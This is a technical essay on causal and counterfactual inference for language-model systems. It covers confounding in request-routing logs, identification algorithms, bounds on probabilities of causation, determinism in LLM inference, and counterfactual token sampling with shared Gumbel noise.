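The weights also have to be accurate. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs from 23 sessions and estimated the system's choice probabilities afterwards with fitted classifiers. For the choice of tool, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.157. An error of that size on a true probability of 0.2 could turn a weight of 5 into anything from about 3 to about 23. Logging the probability when the system makes the choice is much safer.

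Real requests have more than two levels of difficulty, so analysts usually need models to predict success and propensity from long text. Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning, which predicts both the outcome and the choice, then estimates the effect from what those predictions leave unexplained. This makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the two models, but it doesn't correct for a confounder that is missing from the text.

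### Checking the graph

Anyone can check the derivation above line by line, but no amount of logged data on the routing graph's three variables could count against the graph itself. Missing arrows in a graph sometimes imply independences that logged data could show to be false. The routing graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies none.

Recording more variables can make it possible to test the graph against the data. Suppose server load also influences whether the router turns reasoning on, and the graph has no arrow from load to success. Success should be unrelated to load among requests with the same difficulty and the same reasoning setting. If hard requests with reasoning succeed less often at busy times, the graph is wrong somewhere. Load may affect success directly, perhaps through timeouts, or a hidden factor may affect both reasoning and success. Pearl observes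 that causal assumptions often have testable consequences jointly even when none can be tested alone. Passing such a test doesn't prove the graph is correct, since other graphs may imply the same independence.

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that there is no hidden confounder. For example, the logs might not record how clearly users specified their tasks. Suppose clear hard requests succeed 70% of the time and vague ones 30%, with or without reasoning. If 75% of the hard requests with reasoning were clear, against 25% of those without, the success rates would be 60% and 40%, as in the logs. Reasoning would then have no effect on hard requests, and its overall effect would be 2.5 points instead of 12.5.

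Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple version, clarity matters only for hard requests and adds the same number of points with and without reasoning. The bias among hard requests is then the effect of clarity on success multiplied by the difference in how common clear requests are with and without reasoning. Subtracting that bias gives these overall effects of reasoning:

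| Effect of clarity on success | Clear requests 20 points more common with reasoning | Clear requests 50 points more common with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 40 points | 8.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 points | 7.5 points | 0 points |

Difficulty is a useful benchmark for how much clarity would have to matter. Difficulty changes success by 35 to 50 points, and hard requests are 60 points more common with reasoning than without. To cancel the whole effect of reasoning, clarity would have to matter almost as much among hard requests as difficulty does across all requests. Someone who knows the product has to judge whether that is plausible. For language-model logs, Frauen and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis together with partial identification, which reports the range of answers compatible with the data. They add that adapting sensitivity analysis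 to language-model evaluation is still largely an open problem.

The estimate still depends partly on guesswork, because the graph contains causal assumptions. Every method that draws causal conclusions from logs needs such assumptions, and Pearl argues for stating them in explicit notation so that people can judge them. A reviewer can challenge each missing arrow in the graph separately. For example, an engineer can check the claim that nothing hidden affects both reasoning and success by reading the router's code to see what inputs it uses. If it uses only a logged difficulty score and a random number, the claim is well supported, even if the score is a poor measure of real difficulty, because adjusting for everything that determined the choice is enough. The claim is hard to defend if users can turn reasoning on or off themselves.

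In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study the case where users choose the model. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries more generously. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that such preferences affect the rating but not the text the model generates from a given prompt. This assumption allows front-door adjustment through the text in principle, but the adjustment would require every model to have a realistic chance of producing each text, which is rarely true for long outputs.

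The proposed solution is to randomise the choice of model for a small share of users, learn from those users how people rate a given text, and use this to estimate ratings for texts that each model generates for stored prompts. The confounded logs are used only to reduce estimation error. In one test on news summaries, which simulated both the logs and the experiment, 2,000 confounded records led to better choices of model than 20 randomised records, but slightly worse choices than 200 randomised records. The differences were small enough that noise could explain them. The method also assumes a single exchange with no memory. In a longer conversation, a user's hidden preferences affect the later prompts and therefore the text the model generates.

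## Counterfactuals that experiments cannot settle

Suppose the company with the request router runs an ideal experiment instead of relying on its logs. For each of several million new requests of the same kind, a coin flip decides whether the model reasons before answering. The success rate is 77.5% with reasoning and 65% without, the same as the adjusted averages from the logs. The company now knows the average effect almost exactly, but it still can't tell how many requests succeed only because of reasoning. Reasoning might turn failure into success on 12.5% of requests and never turn success into failure, or it might turn failure into success on 35% and success into failure on 22.5%.

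### Two models with the same experimental results

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models of a medical trial. In both, half the patients have a hidden trait U, and U and the treatment together determine who survives.

| Hidden trait | Model A, treated | Model A, untreated | Model B, treated | Model B, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 (half the patients) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Dies |
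| U = 0 (half the patients) | Dies | Dies | Dies | Survives |

The treatment changes no patient's outcome in model A and reverses every patient's outcome in model B. In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive, so a randomised trial of any size would find no average effect in either model.

A patient who received the treatment and died would have died without it in model A, but would certainly have survived without it in model B. The probability that the treatment caused the death is therefore 0 in model A and 1 in model B, and the trial gives no reason to prefer either model.

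Enrolling more patients doesn't help because each patient is in only one arm. The trial shows how many people survive in each arm, but not whether the same people would survive in both. A blood test for U would distinguish the models, because separate trials in each half of the patients, split by U, would show no effect in model A and a very large effect in model B. Without such a test, the two models predict the same results for every experiment on treatment and survival.

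### How common the problem is

According to Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem, the three levels of causal question stay distinct in almost every SCM, so even complete data from one level leave some question at a higher level unanswered.

"Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions still exist. For example, if every request succeeded with reasoning, the requests that need reasoning would be the ones that fail without it, and an experiment could count them.

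To prove that experiments cannot settle some counterfactuals, Bareinboim and colleagues alter a model slightly. They find two settings of the background factors that lead to different responses to some intervention, and swap those responses with a small probability. They choose the swap so that it leaves the result of every experiment unchanged but changes how often two responses occur together in the same unit.

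The theorem allows for experiments to settle some counterfactuals. It also concerns only what follows from data alone, and someone with a system's code has more than data. But it does mean that an analyst usually has to add an assumption. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general is statistically unverifiable. No amount of data could establish it, even if the analyst knows the time order of all the variables. Data can still refute some of these assumptions.

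### Which counterfactuals follow from experiments

Of the 1,000 requests in the company's logs, the router answered 500 without reasoning, and 400 of those succeeded. How many of the 500 would have succeeded with reasoning? This is a counterfactual question, but subtraction answers it:

1. With reasoning always on, 77.5% of the 1,000 requests would succeed, which is 775.
2. The router did turn reasoning on for the other 500 requests, and 335 of them succeeded. Always-on reasoning would change nothing for these.
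3. The remaining 775 − 335 = 440 successes must come from the 500 requests that the router answered without reasoning. That is 88%, compared with the 80% that actually succeeded.

Shpitser and Pearl point out that this subtraction works for any two-way choice, whatever the causal graph, given an experiment and logs from the same population. It fails with three options. If the router could choose no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning, the subtraction for long reasoning would give a combined total for the other two groups, with no way to divide it between them.

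For harder queries, Shpitser and Pearl's ID* algorithm takes a causal graph and a counterfactual query, and either returns a formula in terms of experimental results or reports failure. An extension, IDC*, handles queries that condition on evidence.

The worked example involves two drugs. The dose X of the first drug affects a variable W, which affects a symptom Y. The dose D of the second drug affects an intermediate symptom Z, which also affects Y. A hidden factor affects both X and Y. A patient took doses x′ and d, and we know that dose d gives this patient intermediate symptom z. The goal is to find the probability that the patient would have had symptom y if the first dose had been x, written P(yₓ | x′, z_d, d).

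1. **Draw the worlds.** The query mentions three: the actual world, one where we set D to d, and one where we set X to x. Each gets its own copy of the graph. All the copies share the same background factors, because they concern the same patient.
2. **Merge the duplicates.** Two copies of a variable are identical if they have the same function, the same background factors and parents with matching values. The patient really took dose d, so setting D to d changes nothing and z_d is simply the observed z. X doesn't affect Z, so the third copy of Z is also the same. The merged drawing is the counterfactual graph, and the query becomes P(yₓ | x′, z, d).
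3. **Replace evidence with actions where possible.** No back-door path connects Z and Y, so observing z is equivalent to setting it, by Rule 2 of do-calculus. D affects Y only through Z, so it drops out. This leaves the probability of y under do(x, z), given x′.
4. **Split the query into groups.** Variables that share hidden causes stay together. X and Y form one group and W forms another, which gives a sum over the values of W: Σ_w P(y under do(x, z, w), and x′) × P(w under do(x)).
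5. **Look for conflicts.** The first term sets X to x but also requires us to observe x′. Here the conflict is harmless. X affects Y only through W, and the term already sets W, so we can delete the x.

The result is

P(yₓ | x′, z_d, d) = Σ_w P(y, x′ | do(z, w)) P(w | do(x)) / P(x′).

Two kinds of experiment provide every term in this formula. One sets Z and W, then records Y and the dose of the first drug that patients take on their own. The other sets that dose and records W.

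If the first drug also affected Y directly, the conflict in step 5 would remain and ID* would fail. Shpitser and Pearl prove that the algorithm is complete, so when it fails, the graph and the experiments are not enough to determine the counterfactual. They also show that whenever X directly affects Y, no set of experiments determines how often a unit would have one outcome under x and a different outcome under x′. One example is the number of requests that succeed only with reasoning.

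ID* works from the graph and ignores how many values each variable can take. If a hidden factor affected both the router's choice and success, ID* would report failure for the 88% figure, even though the subtraction would still be valid. An analyst studying a choice between two options should therefore try the subtraction first.

*Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) describes free software that runs both algorithms and then checks whether observational data could replace the experiments. ID* assumes that the results of every possible experiment are available. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a complete algorithm for the more realistic case where researchers have run only some of them.

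### Bounds when there is no exact answer

A quantity that an experiment cannot identify can still have a limited range. Let q be the share of requests that succeed with reasoning and would fail without it. In a two-by-two table of success and failure with and without reasoning, the experiment's two success rates fix the row and column totals, and q determines every other cell.

| | Would succeed without reasoning | Would fail without reasoning | Total |
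|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed with reasoning | 77.5% − q | q | 77.5% |
| Would fail with reasoning | q − 12.5% | 35% − q | 22.5% |
| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

No cell can be negative, so q must lie between 12.5% and 35%. The experiment can't narrow this further, because every value in that range fits its results perfectly.

Pearl calls q the probability of necessity and sufficiency. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives the narrowest bounds on q that an experiment and logs together allow. Logs sometimes narrow the range, but here neither the logs nor analysing hard and easy requests separately narrows it. With the logs alone and no assumption about confounding, q could be anything from 0 to 43.5%.

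Two related quantities concern requests whose outcome we already know. The probability of necessity is the chance that a request that succeeded with reasoning would have failed without it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a request that failed without reasoning would have succeeded with it. The same kind of counting gives these results:

| Question | Experiment and logs | If reasoning also never hurts |
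|---|---|---|
| What share of all requests succeed only with reasoning? | 12.5% to 35% | 12.5% |
| Of the 335 that succeeded with reasoning, how many needed it? | 25% to 75% | 25% |
| Of the 100 that failed without reasoning, how many would it have saved? | 40% to 100% | 40% |

The last column assumes monotonicity, which here means that no request would succeed without reasoning and fail with it. The bottom-left cell of the earlier table is then zero, so q is exactly 12.5%. Tian and Pearl show that the values in the last column are still valid lower bounds if monotonicity fails.

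There is good reason to doubt monotonicity for language models. Long reasoning can run into a time limit or lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so chance affects whether they succeed. If success with reasoning and success without it were independent among requests of equal difficulty, q would be about 23%, and reasoning would harm about 10% of requests. This assumption fits the experiment's results exactly as well as monotonicity does.

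An experiment can refute monotonicity by showing that reasoning lowers the success rate in some subgroup, but not confirm it. Even if the success rate rises in every subgroup examined, reasoning could still cause some requests to fail while helping more succeed.

Other causal knowledge can also narrow the range, though less drastically. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to use a causal graph that is only partly known. Maringgele and Etesami (2026), in *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, study how to choose which experiments to run. In one of their examples, the probability of necessity and sufficiency could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 based on logs alone. Measuring the outcome under one of the two treatments guarantees a range no wider than 0.5, and measuring it under both guarantees one no wider than 0.4. Even after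 both experiments, the range could still be two-thirds as wide as the original.

### Counterfactuals that an experiment can sample

So far, we have calculated every counterfactual answer. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which counterfactuals we can measure directly instead. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions produces samples from it.

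Their main assumption is that a unit can pass through each causal mechanism at most once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it. Even with an antidote, the patient may have developed a tolerance, so a second trial in effect tests a different unit. (Frozen models escape this constraint because their operators can restore the exact starting conditions.)

Ordinary randomisation replaces a unit's natural choice with a random one, and the natural choice is lost. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe counterfactual randomization, which preserves the natural choice and randomises only the value that later mechanisms receive. The company could easily do this by letting the router choose as usual, logging that choice, and then flipping a coin to decide whether the model reasons. The success rate among requests where the router chose "off" but the coin flip turned reasoning on directly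 estimates the 88% figure. This works just as well with three options, where the subtraction fails.

An example about car colour uses a second method. A computer-vision system issues speeding tickets from traffic footage, and government auditors suspect that it penalises certain colours of car. Colour might also affect speed, for example if other drivers react differently to a red car. To isolate the direct effect of colour on the system's decision, the auditors need to know how often the system would ticket a red car moving at the speed it would have had if it were blue.

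The auditors can measure the direct effect of colour on ticketing by filming blue cars and using video-editing software to turn them red before the system sees the footage. The cars still travel at the speed natural for a blue car, but the system responds to a red one. The direct effect is the ticket rate for the edited footage minus the rate for unedited footage of blue cars. Giving drivers red or blue cars at random doesn't isolate this effect, because it changes both colour and speed. Comparing cars at equal speeds doesn't work either if something hidden, such as an obstacle in the road, affects both the speed and the footage.

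This only works if the edited pixels carry all the information about colour that the system uses, and if the edit changes nothing else. If recolouring leaves visible traces and the system reacts to those, the auditors will mistake that reaction for colour bias. Recolouring some blue cars a slightly different blue would be a useful check.

Raghavan and Bareinboim also give a general test, which uses a list of every variable the query depends on and the intervention under which each appears. If an experimenter can separately control what each mechanism receives, the query is realizable exactly when no variable appears under two different interventions. Success with reasoning and success without it are the same variable under two interventions, so no experiment can sample both for one request. Holland's Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference is thus one consequence of the once-only constraint.

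However, an experiment can sometimes observe two different outcomes for the same individual under conflicting interventions. Suppose one model screens college applicants for admission and another screens them for a scholarship. Researchers can send each model the same CV under a name that suggests a different race, then observe the applicant's admission result as one race and scholarship result as another. In simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained classifiers with a fairness penalty based on ordinary interventions, and nearly half still showed a disparity above 5%. Classifiers trained with a penalty based on the counterfactual measure almost always stayed below 5%.

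A follow-up paper, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026), gives a complete algorithm for deriving further counterfactuals from such data and proves a limit on what any algorithm could derive. If a counterfactual is not realizable even with every possible kind of counterfactual randomization, it is not identifiable from realizable data either, whatever the graph. Identifying it requires assumptions about the form of the functions, such as monotonicity. The company therefore cannot learn from randomization alone exactly how many of the 100 failed requests would have succeeded with reasoning.

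The new data can still narrow the bounds. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated the traffic audit with three car colours. Data from edited footage determined the probability needed for the direct effect, which was 0.686. The data only narrowed the range for the probability that a driver with a known outcome would have received a ticket in a car of another colour. With only two options, their improved formula has no advantage over the subtraction, and it gives the same range of 40% to 100% for the 100 failed requests.

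### Should science do without untestable counterfactuals?

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid argued that much of this effort is misplaced. He objected that nobody can observe a counterfactual or check the modelling assumptions made about it, although the conclusions may depend on them. He called counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting the effects of an action, and recommended ordinary decision analysis instead.

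Dawid's argument is persuasive for many practical choices. To decide whether to leave reasoning on, the company may need only the two success rates, the value of a success and the cost of reasoning. If it cares only about the total number of successes, it doesn't matter whether reasoning rescues 12.5% of requests and harms none or rescues 35% and harms 22.5%. Dawid accepted that counterfactuals are relevant to questions about what caused something that has already happened. Even there, he wanted analysts to pay close attention to what the data can support.

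One reply is that evidence can still rule out some values of an unidentifiable quantity. The experiment puts an upper bound of 35% on the share of all requests that succeed only with reasoning, so it refutes a claim of 50% but not a claim of 20%. A rule that banned both claims would discard the information in that bound.

Some decisions also depend on more than averages. Suppose the company considers breaking an answer that would have been right three times as bad as fixing a wrong one is good. Turning reasoning on is then worthwhile if q is below 18.75% and harmful if it is above. The experiment's results are consistent with either case, so the company has to gather other evidence or decide without knowing whether turning reasoning on would do more good than harm.

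In other cases, bounds are enough to choose an action. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate an addiction programme in which the benefit of counselling depends on whether it helps a participant, harms them or makes no difference. For the whole population, the average benefit could be from −1.3 to 1.6, so counselling everyone could be beneficial or harmful overall. Among people who would not normally have received counselling, the average benefit is between 5.7 and 11.6, and among those who would have, it is between −2.5 and −0.1. The programme should therefore counsel only the first group, although the exact share of people counselling helps remains unknown. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, extend this approach to systems with more variables. They require the analyst to state which counterfactual actions are physically possible, since an experiment can be clearly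 defined mathematically but impossible to perform.

Questions of blame are the hardest to avoid. If a request failed with reasoning off and caused damage, a court or an incident review may ask whether the setting was responsible. The relevant figure is the probability of sufficiency, which lies between 40% and 100%, rather than the average effect of 12.5 points. Because that range includes values on both sides of 50%, these data alone can't support a verdict under the civil-law standard of "more likely than not". Dawid's warning seems right to me here, since an expert who testified to a single number would be reporting an assumption.

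Realizable counterfactuals show that some counterfactuals are observable, but Dawid could accept them with little change to his position. Once the company logs the router's choice before the coin flip, that choice is an ordinary fact about the request, like its length. The 88% is then the average effect of an action in a subgroup, a quantity his approach already allows. His objection still applies to models A and B, because they differ only in something that no experiment on treatment and survival can reveal.

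Pearl (2000) replied to Dawid that counterfactuals have as clear an empirical meaning as any scientific law. Shpitser and Pearl later added that every counterfactual is identifiable in a linear model, so none is metaphysical if we can justify assuming linearity. This assumption is hard to justify. The equation Y = 2X + U, for example, assumes that X has the same effect on every unit, which an experiment can refute but not confirm. Scientists often accept such assumptions because they understand the mechanism, as with a spring or a circuit, but we have much less reason to accept them for the customers of a chatbot.

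### What an SCM can certify

Models A and B imply definite but contradictory answers about the treated patient who died, and no experiment can test either answer. A correct calculation from an SCM therefore shows only that a claim is consistent with the model. The claim is true only if the model's functions match how individual units really respond, which is a stronger requirement than matching experimental results. Whether we can test the claim is a separate question, and one claim about a model may be testable when another is not.

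An analyst can limit how much of the causal model must be taken on trust. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, show that one causal graph can stand for assumptions of very different strength. For example, a graph might show that a choice between two diets affects both body mass index and cholesterol, with no hidden common causes. On an interventional reading, the graph implies that the two measurements are independent among people assigned to the same diet, which a trial can check. On a fully counterfactual reading, it also implies that a person's pair of possible body mass indices, one for each diet, is independent of their pair of possible cholesterol levels. A trial cannot check this because nobody can follow both diets at once.

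Yang and Bareinboim define two intermediate readings that contain only assumptions about realizable distributions, and give rules for inference from them. The stronger readings let researchers answer more questions but are harder to refute. The auditors can use one of the intermediate readings to estimate the direct effect of car colour, so an objection to the untestable part of the full model would not affect their result.

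## Rerunning a trained model on the same input

Anyone who has a frozen model can run it on a prompt, change one activation and run it on the same prompt again. Both runs can start from the same state because the operator can copy the model's whole state and restore it, which experimenters can't do with a patient.

A frozen network is also an unusual causal system because we know its functions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as an SCM:

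H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are lists of activations, and Y is the output. The input is the only background factor. Fixing the input and the intervention determines every activation and the output.

To check the claim that a model would have answered "Rome" instead of "Paris" had one activation in H₂ been zero, a researcher sets that activation to zero, runs f₃ and reads the answer. If it is "Rome", the claim is true of that forward pass. The log contains the prompt, so there are no background factors left to infer. The functions are also known from the code, unlike in the medical trial, where two models fitted the same data but disagreed about the patient who died.

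### Named activations and human concepts

Joshi and colleagues nonetheless write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This applies much more to claims about human concepts than to claims about named activations. A program can test a claim that begins "Had activation 512 in layer 14 been zero" by setting that activation to zero. To test one that begins "Had the model represented this review as negative", someone must first work out which activations carry sentiment and what values they would have had.

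Interpreting an edit as a change to a particular concept needs its own evidence. Joshi and colleagues discuss sparse shift autoencoders, a method for finding concepts by comparing pairs of texts that differ in some respects. Under certain assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary between the texts. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it recovers a mixture of the two. Editing that mixture and rerunning the model gives a repeatable result, but doesn't show the effect of changing sentiment alone.

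### What has to stay the same

A rerun isolates the effect of an edit only if everything else stays fixed:

- **Weights:** the exact version of the model, in the same numerical format.
- **Prompt:** every token (word or piece of a word) that the model received, including the system prompt and earlier messages.
- **Decoding settings:** the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens.
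- **Random seed:** the number that starts the random number generator, or better, the generator's state at each token.
- **Tool results:** the text that searches or programs returned, copied from the log and not fetched again.
- **Numerical set-up:** the serving software, the type and number of GPUs, and the way the server groups requests into batches.

The numerical set-up is easy to overlook, but it can change a model's answer even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when it was run 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

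Rerunning a trained model on the same input can give different answers because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions in its GPU programs often depends on the size of the batch. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers switched to GPU programs that use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

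Rounding is most likely to change a model's output when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another run "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. The paper tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With 16-bit arithmetic, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, though the exam has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers shift accuracy a lot. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero.

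Serving software now offers deterministic modes, but they don't always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities, bit for bit. The batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular serving program, passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 3 4B, the logits from one version of that mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batches.

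Another test by Qin and colleagues applies to counterfactuals that start partway through an answer, where the model originally wrote the earlier words one at a time but the rerun feeds them in together. One version of the deterministic mode in SGLang, a rival program, produced identical logits in only 3 of 384 such comparisons on Llama. Different logits don't always lead to different words, and the researchers note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Their own engine, which has a machine-checked proof of determinism, produced identical logits in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

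Requiring exact repeats can make inference much slower. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. Newer systems have reduced the slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes batch-invariant GPU programs with minimal overhead.

Testing an edit starts with rerunning the model unchanged. If the output matches the log exactly, a second rerun with the edit shows what the edit does. If it doesn't match, repeating the unchanged run at several batch sizes shows how much the output varies from rounding alone. An edit that reverses a near-tie between tokens may have had no more effect than the larger batches on a busier server, but one that lowers a token's probability from 95% to 5% clearly has. For an answer from a commercial service, the original batch is usually lost, so it remains an unknown background factor.

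### When the model samples its words

Above temperature zero, a model draws each token at random from the probabilities the network computes, so a counterfactual about sampled text depends on how the draw works.

Suppose a model gave token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and drew A. A small edit to the prompt would have made them equally likely. Would the model still have produced A? Imagine that the sampler picks a random number U between 0 and 1, and that in the original run it chose A because U was below 0.6. Here are three ways the edited run could work:

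| Draw in the edited run | Rule for choosing A | Chance of A again |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise | The same U is below 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 = 83% |
| Independent redraw | A new U is below 0.5 | 50% |
| Reversed noise | The same U is above 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.6 = 17% |

Under all three rules, the model produces A 60% of the time before the edit and 50% of the time after it, so no number of sampled answers can show which rule is correct. The 83% and 17% are also the highest and lowest values that any mechanism could give. A can come up in both runs on at most 50% of draws, and must do so on at least 60% + 50% − 100% = 10%. Dividing these by 60%, the share of draws that give A before the edit, gives the two limits.

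With access to the code, we can find out which rule the sampler uses, but the rule may be arbitrary. A common sampler lays the options' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the option where the random number U lands. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that the order of the options can change the counterfactual outcome. In its example, four outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and the second one occurs. An intervention changes the probabilities to 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. With the same U, the result switches to the third outcome, or to the fourth if the last two swap places. The switch to the third outcome is strange because the intervention made that outcome less likely and left the second as likely as before.

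To rule out such results, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the result can switch to another outcome only if the intervention multiplied that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the original outcome's. If the edit had instead raised A's probability from 60% to 70%, the model would certainly have drawn A again. With only two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity, which gives the 83% in the table.

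Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this condition:

1. Take the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. Add a separate random number to each one, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution.
3. Output the token with the highest total.

This method draws every token with exactly the right probability. To get a counterfactual, one changes the probabilities and keeps the random numbers.

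Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler for two language models that reuses the original run's random noise after the text is changed. It stores the random number generator's state at every token, because reusing only the seed would restart the generator from its first number when a rerun begins partway through an answer. In one story, they changed the captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With shared noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the plot later diverged, and the captain found her lost love instead of losing everyone she cared about. Across 4,000 altered answers, shared noise kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did. Common settings that exclude unlikely tokens can break the guarantee of counterfactual stability, but in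 their tests shared noise still kept the text closer under those settings.

If nobody stored the random numbers, an analyst can infer a plausible set from the text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They draw noise that would have led the original model to write the observed sentence, then use the same noise to generate text from an edited model. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome, but it also changed unrelated sentences that began with words from Wikipedia by about 10% to 15%, measured by edit distance. Identical probabilities always produce identical text under shared Gumbel noise, so these changes are side effects of the edit. Their size depends on the choice of Gumbel noise, and no output data can confirm that choice.

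### Replay, rerun or bound

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for a much simpler way to find out what a model might have said to a different prompt, which is to send it that prompt. The original answer is irrelevant under this method, so the correct figure in the example with tokens A and B is 50%.

He treats the draw of each token as truly random. On that view, the original run shows only what the model produced after one exact sequence of tokens. Each token depends on all the text before it, so a different prompt changes the conditions of every draw, and every token must be drawn again.

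In the earlier coin bet, the coin would have landed the same way if you had called tails, because your call doesn't affect it. Shared noise likewise holds the sampler's random number fixed when the prompt changes. Beckers disagrees with this approach. Beckers accepts that computers generate such a number, but regards it as an irrelevant implementation detail. If the seed comes from the clock, what the model would have said could depend on when the prompt arrived.

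This is a good reason to ignore the noise when asking how a model tends to behave. It is less convincing for an incident review, where the log may contain the random state. If it does, that state is a recorded fact about the run, and replaying it shows what that system would have produced under the intervention.

Beckers also objects that Gumbel-max sampling assumes more than counterfactual stability. In his example, taken from *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the middle one occurs. A change then makes the probabilities 40%, 0% and 60%. Rerunning gives the first and third outcomes 40% and 60%, but Gumbel-max gives them 35% and 65%, even though nothing in the observation favours the third outcome.

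Lally and colleagues calculate bounds over every mechanism that fits the probabilities. Without further assumptions, either outcome could have any probability from 0% to 100%. They then assume counterfactual stability. They also assume that observing an outcome never makes that outcome less likely in the counterfactual case, and never makes an outcome that could have occurred but didn't more likely. With these assumptions, the bounds shrink to exactly 40% and 60%. No one can verify the assumptions from sampled outputs, so someone who needs a safe answer should report the wide bounds too.

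The right method depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Method |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct what a logged system would have produced | Replay its actual sampler from the recorded random state |
| Estimate how often a changed prompt leads to some result | Rerun many times with fresh noise |
| Compare two versions of a text with less variation from sampling | Use shared Gumbel noise |
| Judge one past output when the sampler or its noise is unknown | Report bounds over all compatible mechanisms |

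Fresh noise is also suitable for finding a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer. Beckers points out that counterfactual stability makes such changes harder to find, because it favours the original output.

### Agents that act on the world

A language-model agent doesn't only write text. It may send emails, edit files or buy things, and then respond to what happens. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe this with two functions, each with its own noise:

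action = f_A(state, agent noise)

next state = f_S(state, action, environment noise).

An operator who has the model can rerun f_A, but the second function may include customers, colleagues and other companies' software, which nobody can reset to an earlier state.

One example is the claim that an assistant would have asked for confirmation before sending an email if the user had left out the word "urgent". If the assistant takes the same steps up to that point, the logged tool results are enough to check the claim. The log can't be used to check how the user would have replied, because the assistant never asked the question in the original run. An exact rerun therefore has to stop at the first action whose consequences aren't in the log. Developers can continue past that point if the assistant works in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and they can restore all the sandbox's files, databases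 and clocks. To extend the results from the sandbox to real customers, they need to argue that the two behave alike.

Even when the agent's own choice can be rerun, reusing the same noise for each token can give a misleading answer. In an example from Pona and colleagues, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to pick "2" again, although its first choice suggests that it is cautious. Pona and colleagues instead carry over a description of the action, such as "cautious" or "courageous", and find actions in the new scene that fit it. This preserves the meaning of the choice, but the answer depends on which description the analyst picks.

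When analysts can't reset an environment, they need a model of how it responds. Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this with simulated sepsis patients. They learn the probabilities of a patient's next state from past records, assume Gumbel-max noise, and estimate how each patient would have fared under a new treatment policy. They propose using the estimates to select cases for doctors to review. This limited use is sensible because analysts can't confirm the noise assumption from the records.

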